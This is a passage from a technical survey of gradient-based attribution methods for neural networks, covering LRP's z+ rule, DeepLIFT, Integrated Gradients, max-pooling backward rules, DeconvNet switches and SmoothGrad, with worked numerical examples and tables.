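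Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of network to a similar accuracy (93.47%) and compared 1,000 z+ maps. The maps looked the same whether they explained the correct answer or a wrong answer from the same category, but they highlighted other objects when the question changed.

They trace this to the network's design, which joins an encoding of the question to the image features before the fully connected layers. A new question therefore changes the activations in those layers, which the z+ rule uses to divide the relevance. If only the answer changes, the backward pass starts from a different point, but convergence removes the effect of that difference. The benchmark varies the question but never the answer being explained, so a method can score highly on it without responding to the answer.

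The unchanged map for a wrong answer can be acceptable. If the question asks for an object's shape, the evidence for "sphere" and for "cube" lies on the same object. The CLEVR-XAI paper makes a similar point about image classifiers, which process an image the same way for every class until the last layer. But a map that explains the answer should still distinguish evidence for it from evidence against it, and the z+ rule cannot. Sixt and Landgraf add that the map would not reveal a change to the final layers that made the network answer "sphere" instead of "cube".

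LRP's developers later sought more information than a single heatmap gives. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) observe that heatmaps for bird species almost always highlight the head or upper body, whichever bird they explain. Their method restricts the backward pass to chosen hidden channels and shows example images for each, which can reveal that one channel responds to red spots and another to black eyes. A channel's relevance can differ between classes even where their heatmaps match. The layers below the chosen channel keep their propagation rules, so wherever those layers use z+, the fine detail of the channel's heatmap is still subject to convergence.

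## DeepLIFT, which replaces the derivative with a finite difference

The z+ rule makes attribution maps insensitive to the class because it drops negative weights. DeepLIFT keeps both positive and negative weights and changes only the gates of the nonlinear units. Each gate becomes the slope of the nonlinearity between the value the unit receives for the input and the value it receives for a reference input that the user chooses. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje proposed the method in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*.

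The attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the reference, a property called summation-to-delta. The choice of reference depends on what the user wants to compare the input with. Shrikumar and colleagues used a black image for handwritten digits. For DNA, they used either the average frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence.

### The Rescale rule

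Suppose a unit with activation function f receives z for the input and z̄ for the reference. The Rescale rule sets its gate to the change in output divided by the change in input:

(f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

For a ReLU, this ratio is 1 if z and z̄ are both positive, 0 if both are negative, and between 0 and 1 if they have opposite signs. When z and z̄ are almost equal, the rule uses the derivative to avoid dividing by a tiny number. The backward pass otherwise runs as usual, and the last step multiplies the result by the input minus the reference.

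In the three-unit network, take the input (2, 1) and the reference (0, 2).

| Unit | Receives at (0, 2) | Receives at (2, 1) | Change in input | Change in output | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −3 | −2 | 2/3 |

For class A, multiplying the output weights (1, −2, 1) by the gates gives (1, −2/3, 2/3). The signal at x₁ is 1 − 2/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, and the signal at x₂ is 1 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 7/3. The inputs changed by 2 and −1, so the attributions are (−2/3, −7/3). They sum to −3, which equals the change in class A's score from 4 to 1. For class B, the attributions are (10/3, −7/3). They sum to 1, which equals the change in class B's score from 4 to 5.

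With the reference (0, 0), the rule gives (−2, 3) for class A, the same as gradient times input. The attribution of x₂ is positive with this reference because x₂ rises from 0 to 1, but negative with the reference (0, 2) because x₂ falls from 2 to 1. Interpreting a DeepLIFT map therefore requires knowing its reference.

The rule handles saturation. In f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), moving from x = 0 to x = 2 changes the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the gate is ½ and x receives the full change in f, which is 1.

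The Rescale rule can also remove jumps. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.01, gradient times input assigns 10.01 to x and leaves −10 for the bias, but just below x = 10 it assigns 0 to x. Rescale with a zero reference assigns 0.01 to x at x = 10.01. Shrikumar and colleagues present this continuity as a general advantage, but it requires z̄ to be nonzero. If z̄ = 0, the gate is 1 for any positive z and 0 for any negative z, just like the ordinary gate. In a network without biases, an all-zero reference makes z̄ zero at every unit, so Rescale jumps wherever gradient times input does.

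### Ancona's modified gates

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) shows that DeepLIFT and LRP's ε rule can be written in the same form as the gradient. All three methods multiply the weights and gates along each path in the backward pass, then sum the products over all paths. They differ only in the gate and the final factor.

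| Method | Gate | Final factor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | f′(z) | x |
| ε rule | f(z) / z | x |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄) | x − x̄ |

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) give the proofs in *A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. For the ε rule, they ignore the small stabilising constant and use the same layer-by-layer argument that equates the z rule with gradient times input, but take f(z)/z as the gate. For DeepLIFT, a linear layer passes the signal through its ordinary weights, and the slopes at the activation functions are the modified gates, so the two backward passes are identical.

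For a ReLU, f(z)/z is 1 or 0, the same as the ordinary gate. If the reference is zero, the network has no biases and f(0) = 0, then every z̄ is zero and the DeepLIFT gate is also f(z)/z. This doesn't hold for the sigmoid, because its value at zero is ½. At z = 0.01, the sigmoid's f(z)/z is about 50, while its slope is about ¼. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε rule failed to produce meaningful maps with sigmoid and softplus activations, and they suspect that these large gates are the cause.

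They call the scores before the final multiplication local and those after it global. In their example, a model predicts capital as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second. The local scores, 1.05 and 10, show how much an extra dollar in each investment would add to the predicted capital. The global scores, 105,000 and 10,000, show how much each investment contributes to that prediction.

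### Agreement with Integrated Gradients

The Integrated Gradients method of Sundararajan and colleagues averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The line from (0, 2) to (2, 1) consists of the points (2α, 2 − α) and crosses the boundary x₁ = x₂ at α = 2/3. The gradient of class A is (0, 2) before the crossing and (−1, 3) after it, so its average along the line is (−1/3, 7/3). Multiplying this elementwise by (2, −1) gives (−2/3, −7/3), the same attributions as Rescale.

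The two methods agree on every network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit's input changes at a constant rate along the line. For unit 2, it rises from −2 to 1 and is positive for the last third, so the unit's average gate is 1/3. In general, the average of f′ between z̄ and z equals the Rescale gate, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Only constant weights multiply this gate, so averaging the gates gives the same result as averaging the whole gradient.

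This argument fails with more layers because a deeper unit's input need not change at a constant rate, and the average of a product of gates need not equal the product of their averages.

DeepLIFT takes much less computation than Integrated Gradients, because it needs one backward pass where Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. Ancona and colleagues tested whether it is also a good approximation of Integrated Gradients. For each input, they removed 100 random sets of features of each size and correlated the change in output with the sum of the removed features' attributions. The two methods behaved very similarly across most of their image and text models, but diverged on an LSTM, a recurrent network that multiplies activations together.

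### Two networks for the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues construct a pair of small networks on which the difference is easy to see:

F₁ = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

F₂ = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The terms ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both networks output 0, so the two networks compute the same function. Their output rises from 0 at the zero reference to 1 at (3, 1).

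| Network | Gate for x₁ | Gate for x₂ | Outer gate | Rescale | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F₁ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| F₂ | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | (2, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) |

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the points (3α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The output is 0 until α = ½, after which the gradient is (1, −1), so the average gradient is (½, −½). Multiplying by the input (3, 1) gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5), however the function is written.

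In F₂, the value that reaches the outer ReLU starts at 0, falls to −1/3, returns to 0 halfway along the line and ends at 1. The ReLU is off for the first half of the line, but Rescale uses only the endpoint values, 0 and 1, so it sets the ReLU's gate to 1.

This is how the chain rule fails for finite differences. The failure requires a function with several inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues write it as an inequality between single quotients, but there the intermediate difference cancels and the two sides are equal. With several inputs, the gradient is unique because it must give the change in every direction, while many vectors can match a finite difference, which fixes the change in only one direction. For example, (½, −½), from F₁, and (⅔, −1), from F₂, both have a dot product of 1 with (3, 1). DeepLIFT's layer-by-layer multiplication produces one of these vectors, and which one depends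 on the intermediate steps.

The signals also differ in whether they are derivatives of anything. The average gradient in Integrated Gradients, before the final multiplication, is the exact gradient of

G(x) = ∫₀¹ [F(x′ + α(x − x′)) − F(x′)] / α dα

because differentiating the numerator with respect to x produces a factor α that cancels the denominator. Here, where x₂ > 0 and u = x₁ − x₂ exceeds 1, the model computes u − 1 and G is u − 1 − ln u. Rescale on F₁ gives the gradient of this same G for positive inputs.

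Rescale's signal on F₂ is not the gradient of any continuous function. For x₁ > 1 and x₂ > 0, the signal is ((x₁ − 1)/x₁, −1) where the output is positive and (0, 0) where the outer ReLU is off. At the boundary point (3, 2), the two values differ by (⅔, −1). The dot product of this difference with the boundary's direction, (1, 1), is −⅓, but it would be 0 if the signal were the gradient of a continuous function.

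That jump occurs because the reference puts the outer ReLU at its kink. Adding a bias of 1 to the outer unit removes the jump, but the signal still fails the cross-derivative test. At (3, 4), for example, the two cross-derivatives are −1/6 and −1/4.

### Whether attributions should depend on the implementation

Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, without reference to hidden units. Training could also produce different weights for the same function depending on the random initialization, and they consider it undesirable for explanations to differ as a result. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that without this invariance, attributions may carry information about the architecture.

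The requirement also helps to single out a method. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, by which only methods that integrate the gradient along a path satisfy implementation invariance, completeness and two further conditions. These are that inputs with no effect on the function get zero, and that attributions for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their attributions. Among single paths, only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs equally.

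Sarpong and Commey treat implementation invariance as one condition among several. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that which of two explanations is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers. A user might reasonably give up implementation invariance to learn about the internal computation. For example, in F₂ the hidden unit for x₁ rises by 2 and the one for x₂ rises by 1, and Rescale's attributions of (2, −1) reflect exactly those changes.

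That defence works for a developer who inspects the hidden units. It is weaker for a heatmap over pixels, because the reader normally sees only the input and the prediction and cannot tell which part of the map comes from the architecture. If the map is meant to show how the prediction depends on the input, two different maps for the same function cannot both be right.

### RevealCancel

The Rescale rule can give an input zero attribution when another input cancels its effect. Consider min(x₁, x₂), written as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), at (x₁, x₂) = (1, 3) with a reference of (0, 0). The ReLU receives 1 − 3 = −2, so its gate is 0 and Rescale gives attributions of (1, 0), as does Integrated Gradients. Yet if x₂ had stayed at 0, raising x₁ to 1 would not have changed the output.

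Shrikumar and colleagues designed the RevealCancel rule for such cases. It separates the change in a unit's input into its positive part Δz⁺ and its negative part Δz⁻, and gives each part its own gate. The output change assigned to the positive part is its average effect when added before and after the negative part:

Δy⁺ = ½[f(z̄ + Δz⁺) − f(z̄)] + ½[f(z̄ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z̄ + Δz⁻)]

Swapping the positive and negative parts gives Δy⁻, and the gate for each part is its Δy divided by its Δz. In the example, adding the +1 first raises the ReLU's output by 1, while adding it after the −3 has no effect, so Δy⁺ is the average, ½. The same calculation for the −3 gives Δy⁻ = −½. The ReLU enters the formula with a minus sign, so the attributions are (½, ½).

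This resembles the Shapley value, which averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs can change from their reference values to their actual ones. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same minimum at the same point and call a preference between the even split and (1, 0) "somewhat subjective". The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both satisfy implementation invariance, so this axiom does not settle the choice.

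RevealCancel only approximates the Shapley value, as class A of the three-unit network shows at (2, 1).

| Reference | Rescale | RevealCancel | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (−2, 3) | (−1.5, 2.5) | (−1.5, 2.5) |
| (0, 2) | (−2/3, −7/3) | (−2/3, −7/3) | (−1/2, −5/2) |

With the reference (0, 0), the two inputs push each of units 2 and 3 in opposite directions, so RevealCancel treats the inputs separately. With the reference (0, 2), they push each unit in the same direction, so RevealCancel groups them and divides the group's effect in proportion to how far each input pushes the unit, as Rescale does.

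Shrikumar and colleagues compared the rules on 1,000 images per digit task. They erased up to 20% of the pixels, chosen to turn an 8 into a 3 or a 6, and measured how far the classifier's output shifted towards the new digit. RevealCancel did best, and replacing it with Rescale on various layers worsened the result. Integrated Gradients performed about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that saturation was uncommon in this network.

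The DeepLIFT paper also reports an experiment with a network trained to detect two DNA patterns, GATA1 and TAL1, in simulated sequences. For the task of detecting both together, Rescale, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input occasionally gave TAL1 no positive score even when it was clearly present. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this, but Rescale produced less noise in the convolutional layers. A detector that stays below its threshold may be receiving only noise. Rescale gives that noise a gate of 0, while RevealCancel can give its positive and negative parts nonzero scores.

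### How negative weights preserve the class

Apart from the z rule, DeepLIFT was the only backward rule that passed all of Sixt and colleagues' tests. It avoids the rank-one convergence of the z+ rule because its positive and negative signals can influence each other. A negative weight turns a positive signal negative, and the next negative weight can make it positive again.

To check this explanation, Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing by passing the positive signal only through positive weights and the negative signal only through negative weights. The positive signal then passes through a chain of non-negative matrices. The negative signal effectively does too, because the product of two non-positive matrices is non-negative. This ablation converged about as fast as the z+ rule, as expected from the theory.

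A small example shows the difference. Suppose every layer has three units, all gates are 1, and each backward step replaces the signal (a, b, c) with

(a + c − b, b + a − c, c + b − a)

The table shows the signal after four layers, with and without the negative terms.

| Signal starts at | All weights | Positive weights only |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (−5, −5, 11) | (5, 5, 6) |
| Unit 2 | (11, −5, −5) | (6, 5, 5) |

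The two results have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the positive weights alone, and would look nearly the same as heatmaps, but the similarity is −0.50 with all the weights. Rescale uses the same gate for positive and negative changes, so its backward pass is the ordinary one with fractional gates, and it keeps these differences.

### Software and missing rules

Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch, implements only the Rescale rule. It runs the input and the reference through the network in one batch. At each supported nonlinear operation, it replaces the derivative with the change in output divided by the change in input, but uses the derivative if the input change is below 10⁻¹⁰. The original DeepLIFT package also offers RevealCancel, and its genomics setting applies RevealCancel to fully connected layers and Rescale to convolutional ones. SHAP extends the method by averaging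 over many references.

All such software must identify which operations require a new gate. If an operation has no registered rule, the software usually uses the operation's ordinary derivative, which is correct for a linear operation but generally wrong for a nonlinear one. For example, Captum's code has a rule for squaring but none for cubing. For x³ at x = 2 with a zero reference, the derivative is 12, so the attribution is 12 × 2 = 24, although the output changes by only 8.

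Products cause a similar error. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). With a zero reference, the output rises from 0 to 2 at (3, 1), but using the ordinary derivative for the product gives attributions of (2, 2), which sum to 4. Captum's current code instead averages each factor's effect over the two orders in which the factors can change from their reference values, which gives (1, 1). PyHealth, a library for medical models, applies Rescale only to elementwise activation functions and uses ordinary derivatives for other operations.

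tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* shows the effect on a network that predicts where the protein GATA2 binds to DNA. The output to be explained included a custom operation that multiplied scores by their softmax probabilities. Without a rule for it, the attributions missed the change in output by 0.66 to 1.40 across 20 references. After the author registered the operation, the error fell below 10⁻⁶.

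The faulty map still looked plausible. It highlighted a weak version of the binding pattern, which disappeared from the corrected map, and the network's prediction showed little sign of binding there. The version of Captum used in this test did not warn of the error. The tangermeme library compares the sum of the attributions with the output change on every run and warns the user if they don't match. According to its documentation, errors routinely above 0.01 come from a missing rule, while rounding errors are usually below 0.001.

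The check detects a missing rule only when its absence changes the sum. It cannot detect dependence on the implementation, since Rescale's maps for F₁ and F₂, (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1), both sum to 1.

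## Four ways to send a signal back through max-pooling

A backward rule for max-pooling must divide the signal among the several inputs in a window, whereas a rule for ReLU only has to choose a gate for one input. The gradient sends the whole signal to the largest input, even when another is almost as large.

Suppose a window holds (3, 2.9, 1, 0), so its output is 3, and a signal of 1 comes back. The table shows how four rules divide the signal before and after the second value rises to 3.1 and becomes the largest.

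| Rule | Window (3, 2.9, 1, 0) | Window (3, 3.1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Winner (the gradient) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Proportional to activation | (0.43, 0.42, 0.14, 0) | (0.42, 0.44, 0.14, 0) |
| Softened choice, temperature 0.3 | (0.58, 0.42, 0.00, 0.00) | (0.42, 0.58, 0.00, 0.00) |
| DeepLIFT, reference window (1, 2, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |

### The winner rule

The winner rule gives the exact derivative of the window's output. It holds as long as the same value stays largest, so here the second value can rise by almost 0.1 without affecting the output. Once the second value passes 3, it receives the whole signal. The rule conserves the total signal, and multiplying the signal by the activations and summing gives 3, the window's output.

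Guided backpropagation and the original version of LRP both use this winner-take-all rule. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016), which applies LRP to a text classifier, notes the analogy with ordinary backpropagation. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) also uses the rule, and divides the relevance equally when several time steps tie for the maximum. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which describes attribution in terms of game theory, includes a deterministic pooling rule that likewise sends everything to the winner.

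### The proportional rule

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* recommends dividing relevance in proportion to activation instead:

Rⱼ = (xⱼ / Σₖ xₖ) R

The aim is continuity, meaning a small change in the input should not cause a large change in the explanation. In the example, raising the second value from 2.9 to 3.1 changes each share by less than 0.02.

The paper recommends this formula for all ℓp-pooling, a family that runs from sum-pooling at p = 1 to max-pooling as p goes to infinity. The formula matches gradient times input for sum-pooling, but for general p, gradient times input gives the share xⱼᵖ / Σₖ xₖᵖ, which approaches the winner rule as p grows. The proportional rule therefore treats max-pooling as if it were a rescaled sum.

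The rule's effect also depends on whether it divides relevance or the gradient. Dividing a relevance of 3 gives (1.30, 1.26, 0.43, 0), which still sums to 3. Kim and colleagues offer the rule as an option in RectGrad, where it divides the gradient. The divided gradient still sums to 1, but multiplying each share by its unit's activation gives a total of 2.67 instead of 3. The option also changes which units can pass RectGrad's threshold, because units below the maximum can now receive a nonzero signal.

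The divided gradient is not the derivative of any function, because its cross-derivatives are unequal. Its first two components are x₁/S and x₂/S, where S is the sum of the window. At (3, 2.9, 1, 0), the derivative of the first with respect to x₂ is −0.063, and the derivative of the second with respect to x₁ is −0.061.

### The softened choice

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, keep the forward maximum but divide the backward signal with a softmax:

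pⱼ = exp(xⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(xₖ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how widely the rule spreads the signal. At the default of 0.3, the two largest values share almost all of it. At 0.01, the largest value in the example receives more than 99.99%, so the rule is almost the same as the gradient.

They motivate the rule by asking which value would be the largest if the activations varied slightly. Averaging the winner rule over such variations gives each value a weight equal to its probability of being the largest. These probabilities equal the softmax weights if the variation is independent Gumbel noise with scale τ. With τ = 0.3, the second value would be the largest about 42% of the time.

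For a single window, the softened signal is the exact gradient of a smooth maximum, τ ln Σₖ exp(xₖ/τ). At (3, 2.9, 1, 0) with τ = 0.3, this function equals 3.16, but the model's max-pooling still passes 3 to the layers above. The complete backward pass through a network is therefore generally not the gradient of a network with smooth pooling.

Multiplying every activation in the window by 10 leaves the proportional shares unchanged, because they depend on the ratios between activations. The softmax depends on the differences, so the winner's softmax share rises from 58% to 97%. The same temperature can therefore spread the signal widely in one layer and hardly at all in another. Satkiewicz and colleagues list their use of shared temperatures as a limitation.

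*From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (2019) derives a similar rule, called "max-take-most", and shows that it conserves relevance. The forward operation in that paper is a soft maximum, so the backward weights match what the model computes.

### Small changes and larger ones

Multiplying each signal by a change in the window gives a predicted change in the output. The next table compares these predictions with the actual change, starting from (3, 2.9, 1, 0) each time.

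| Change | Actual effect | Winner | Proportional | Softened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 rises to 2.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2.9 rises to 3.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 falls to 0 | −0.1 | −3 | −1.30 | −1.75 |
| 2.9 falls to 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.22 | −1.21 |

The winner rule is exact for the small rise, but it greatly overstates the effect of removing the largest value, because max-pooling would then output the second-largest value. Spreading the signal reduces that error but wrongly predicts that removing the second-largest value would change the output. Neither way of spreading the signal therefore reliably describes larger changes.

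### Why a runner-up might deserve credit

Removing or slightly changing only the second-largest value in the window does not change the output. That value can still receive credit under the Shapley value, which averages how much each value adds to the output over every order in which the values could enter the window. When the second-largest value enters before the largest, it raises the maximum.

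*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, gives a fast way to compute Shapley values for a maximum. Starting from an all-zero reference, the calculation for (3, 2.9, 1, 0) can proceed in steps:

- The first three values all reach 1, so they share the rise from 0 to 1 and get 1/3 each.
- Two values reach 2.9, so they share the rise from 1 to 2.9 and get 0.95 each.
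- Only the first value reaches 3, so it gets the last 0.1.

The credits are (1.38, 1.28, 0.33, 0), which sum to 3. After the second value rises to 3.1, they become (1.33, 1.43, 0.33, 0). Like the proportional shares, they change gradually, but they have a defined meaning in terms of the maximum. For M inputs, the method takes on the order of M² steps, whereas checking every subset takes on the order of M2ᴹ.

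Computing Shapley values for a pooling window assumes that each value can be absent while the others stay. In an image network, neighbouring values in a window come from overlapping patches, so often no change to the image would remove one without changing the others. The SHAP paper's Deep SHAP also combines Shapley values from separate parts of the network, which only approximates the Shapley values of the pixels.

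### Rules that use a reference

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), the first DeepLIFT paper, multiplies the signal to the winner by the output's change from the reference divided by the winner's change. With the reference window (1, 2, 0, 0), the output rises from 2 to 3 and the winner from 1 to 3, so the multiplier is ½. Multiplying the winner's change of 2 by ½ gives it a credit of 1, the full change in output. The rule conserves this change rather than the signal. With an all-zero reference, the multiplier is 1 and the rule matches the gradient.

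The same paper has a different rule for maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums. The rule follows the straight line from the reference to the input and averages the weights of whichever sum is largest at each point. Max-pooling is a special case in which each sum is a single value, so this rule also applies to the window. The second value is the largest for the first 10/11 of the line.

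| Method, reference (1, 2, 0, 0) | Credit to the first value | Credit to the second value |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT's max rule | 1 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT's maxout rule | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Shapley value | 0.55 | 0.45 |

All three account for the same rise of 1, so conserving the change in output does not determine how to divide it.

DeepLIFT's max rule can also assign a change to the wrong value. With the reference window (2, 5, 0, 0), the output falls from 5 to 3 because the second value drops from 5 to 2.9. The rule assigns the whole change of −2 to the first value, although that value rose from 2 to 3, which cannot lower a maximum. If the first value's reference were also 3, the rule would divide by zero.

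The PyTorch code in SHAP and Captum avoids this by assigning a rise in the output to the value that is currently the maximum and a fall to the value that was the maximum in the reference. Here the second value receives the −2, close to its Shapley value of −2.05. The chosen value always changes in the same direction as the output and by at least as much, so the multiplier lies between 0 and 1.

*ONNXExplainer* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023), a tool that packages a model and its explanations in one file, also gives max-pooling its own multiplier. The ordinary gradient would instead assign the first value a credit of 2 for the reference (1, 2, 0, 0), although the output rises by only 1.

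### Switches in DeconvNet

DeconvNet has to undo max-pooling, but it cannot recover the maximum's position or the other values from the maximum alone. Zeiler and Fergus therefore use switches, which record the position of each maximum during the forward pass. Unpooling puts the signal from the layer above at the recorded position and zeros everywhere else. In the example, a signal of 1 becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), as under the winner rule.

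Zeiler and Fergus note that the switches are specific to the image, so the reconstruction from one activation resembles a small piece of that image. Nie and colleagues explain why the switches also make DeconvNet behave like guided backpropagation. DeconvNet ignores whether a ReLU was active in the forward pass. But when max-pooling follows the ReLU, an inactive unit outputs zero, so it can be the maximum only if every unit in the window is inactive. The switches therefore send most of the signal to active units, as the forward gate does in guided backpropagation, and DeconvNet already meets guided backpropagation's other condition by discarding negative signals.

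Nie and colleagues use a stronger version of the approximation, in which max-pooling chooses a unit if and only if the unit is active. This often fails. If the four units in a 2 × 2 window were independently active half the time, 11 windows in 16 would have at least two active units, and the switch would keep only one. In one window in 16, no unit would be active, but DeconvNet would still send a signal to one of them. Overlapping patches make wholly inactive windows more common. Nie and colleagues suggest that such mismatches may cause the texture-like patterns in DeconvNet's maps. The mismatches do not disappear as the number of filters grows, unlike the error in guided backpropagation's recovery of the image.

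Nie and colleagues tested the argument by adding a max-pooling layer to the random network in which DeconvNet had produced only noise. With everything else unchanged, DeconvNet now produced a recognisable cat. The pooling layer had no visible effect on the maps from guided backpropagation or the gradient. This is good evidence that the switches supplied the missing image information, although the researchers judged the result by eye.

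Springenberg and colleagues made the reverse comparison with a network trained without pooling. It reduced the size of its layers with strided convolutions, which skip positions. They then replaced the stride with 2 × 2 max-pooling to obtain switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, while DeconvNet failed completely without them. Springenberg and colleagues explain that the pattern of active ReLUs can substitute for the switches.

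Without switches, DeconvNet still produced usable pictures for the first three layers. Springenberg and colleagues argue that each unit in these layers responds to a fairly fixed pattern, which the weights alone can reveal. Units in higher layers respond to many different patterns, so a reconstruction needs information from a particular image.

Adding the pooling after training could have put DeconvNet at a disadvantage, so Springenberg and colleagues also compared the methods on CaffeNet, which was trained with max-pooling. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures.

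### Experiments that change only the pooling rule

Few experiments isolate the effect of the pooling rule, and most of the evidence is visual. RectGrad's threshold leaves its maps rough, so Kim and colleagues introduced the proportional option, which they report makes the maps smoother.

They also compared RectGrad with and without the proportional pooling rule in a version of their random-patch experiment that used the same patch for every image. RectGrad with the rule assigned the least attribution to the patch of all the methods they tested, though they show this only as a boxplot. Their retraining tests list only one version of RectGrad, so those scores do not measure the effect of the pooling rule.

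Satkiewicz and colleagues tested the softened choice on 1,000 ImageNet images, varying the pooling temperature and keeping all other settings fixed. They measured infidelity, the error in a map's predictions, by changing patches of the image and rescaling the map for the best fit. They also measured max sensitivity, the largest relative change in the map under small changes to the image. Lower is better for both.

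| Pooling temperature | VGG11 infidelity | VGG11 max sensitivity | ResNet50 infidelity | ResNet50 max sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.14 | 0.555 | 5.84 | 0.332 |
| 0.3 | 16.30 | 0.212 | 5.99 | 0.119 |
| 0.5 | 24.13 | 0.208 | 6.08 | 0.114 |

Softening makes the maps more stable, as expected, because a change of winner no longer moves the whole signal, but it does not improve their predictions. On VGG11, the setting closest to the winner rule has the lowest infidelity, and on ResNet50 the differences are small. The effect on infidelity may be larger on VGG11 because it has five max-pooling layers, while ResNet50 has one.

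The infidelity scores vary so widely between images that, on VGG11, their standard deviation is larger than their mean at every temperature. Satkiewicz and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the differences between temperatures. Every setting in the table also softens the ReLU gates, so the results do not show how the pooling rule would perform with the ordinary ReLU derivative. The results also include no comparison of the softened choice with the proportional rule or DeepLIFT's rule.

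## Backward passes that soften the on-off gate

A ReLU's gate jumps from 0 to 1 when the unit's input crosses zero, so two images that look the same can have very different gradient maps. Researchers smooth out these jumps in three ways, which are easy to confuse because their heatmaps look alike. SmoothGrad averages the model's gradients over noisy copies of the input. Softplus replacement replaces every ReLU with a smooth function and differentiates the new network. Backward-only softening keeps the original forward pass but uses gates between 0 and 1 in the backward pass.

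The table applies each method to class A of the three-unit network at (2, 1), where the model's score is 1.

| Method | Map | Function with this gradient | Its value at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (−1, 3) | The model | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.71 | (−0.84, 2.84) | The model averaged over noise | 0.92 |
| Softplus in both passes, β = 1 | (−0.78, 2.68) | A network of softplus units | 0.74 |
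| Soft gates in the backward pass only | (−0.84, 2.84) | The model averaged over noise | 0.92 |

The first and last methods agree here because the network has one hidden layer. In deeper networks they differ, and softening only the backward pass usually gives a result that is not the gradient of any function.

### Averaging over noisy inputs

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved a photograph an imperceptible distance in a random direction and plotted the derivative of the class score with respect to one pixel along the way. The derivative swung sharply, although the model classified every image on the path correctly. They concluded that a local average would be more meaningful than the gradient at a single point, and proposed

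(1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

They chose the settings by eye, mostly on the image classifier Inception v3. Noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the best pictures, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still uses about 50 samples, with noise between 5% and 20%.

This neighbourhood is large. On a 224 × 224 colour image, 10% noise moves the input a Euclidean distance of about 39 times the pixel range, whereas changing one colour value from its minimum to its maximum moves it by one pixel range. The average therefore mixes gradients from a great many linear regions.

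The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

∇ E[f(x + ε)] = E[∇f(x + ε)]

This is why SmoothGrad, with enough samples, returns the gradient of a blurred model. The blurred model's score at x is the original model's average score on noisy copies of x. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) states this for arbitrary networks. Kinks don't affect this result, because an input with Gaussian noise added has zero probability of landing exactly on one.

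*BayesGrad* (2018) instead defines SmoothGrad as the average size of the gradient, and the identity fails under this definition. For the score |x| at x = 0, noise makes the derivative −1 half the time and 1 the other half. The signed average is 0, which matches the derivative of the blurred score, since that score has its minimum there, but the average size is 1.

In the three-unit network, the average sizes for class A at (2, 1) are (0.84, 2.84), which match the signed averages except for the sign of the first entry. But the cross-derivatives of the average-size map differ (−0.25 and 0.25), so it is not the gradient of any function.

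Smilkov and colleagues found that taking absolute values of the gradient gave clearer maps on ImageNet. They suggest that the gradient's sign depends on context in these images, since a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one give derivatives of opposite sign. If a user takes absolute values only after averaging, the average still estimates the gradient of the blurred model.

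In a random sample of 200 images, Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of the gradient or Integrated Gradients. Guided backpropagation gave sharper maps but often failed on images with uniform backgrounds, where SmoothGrad helped most.

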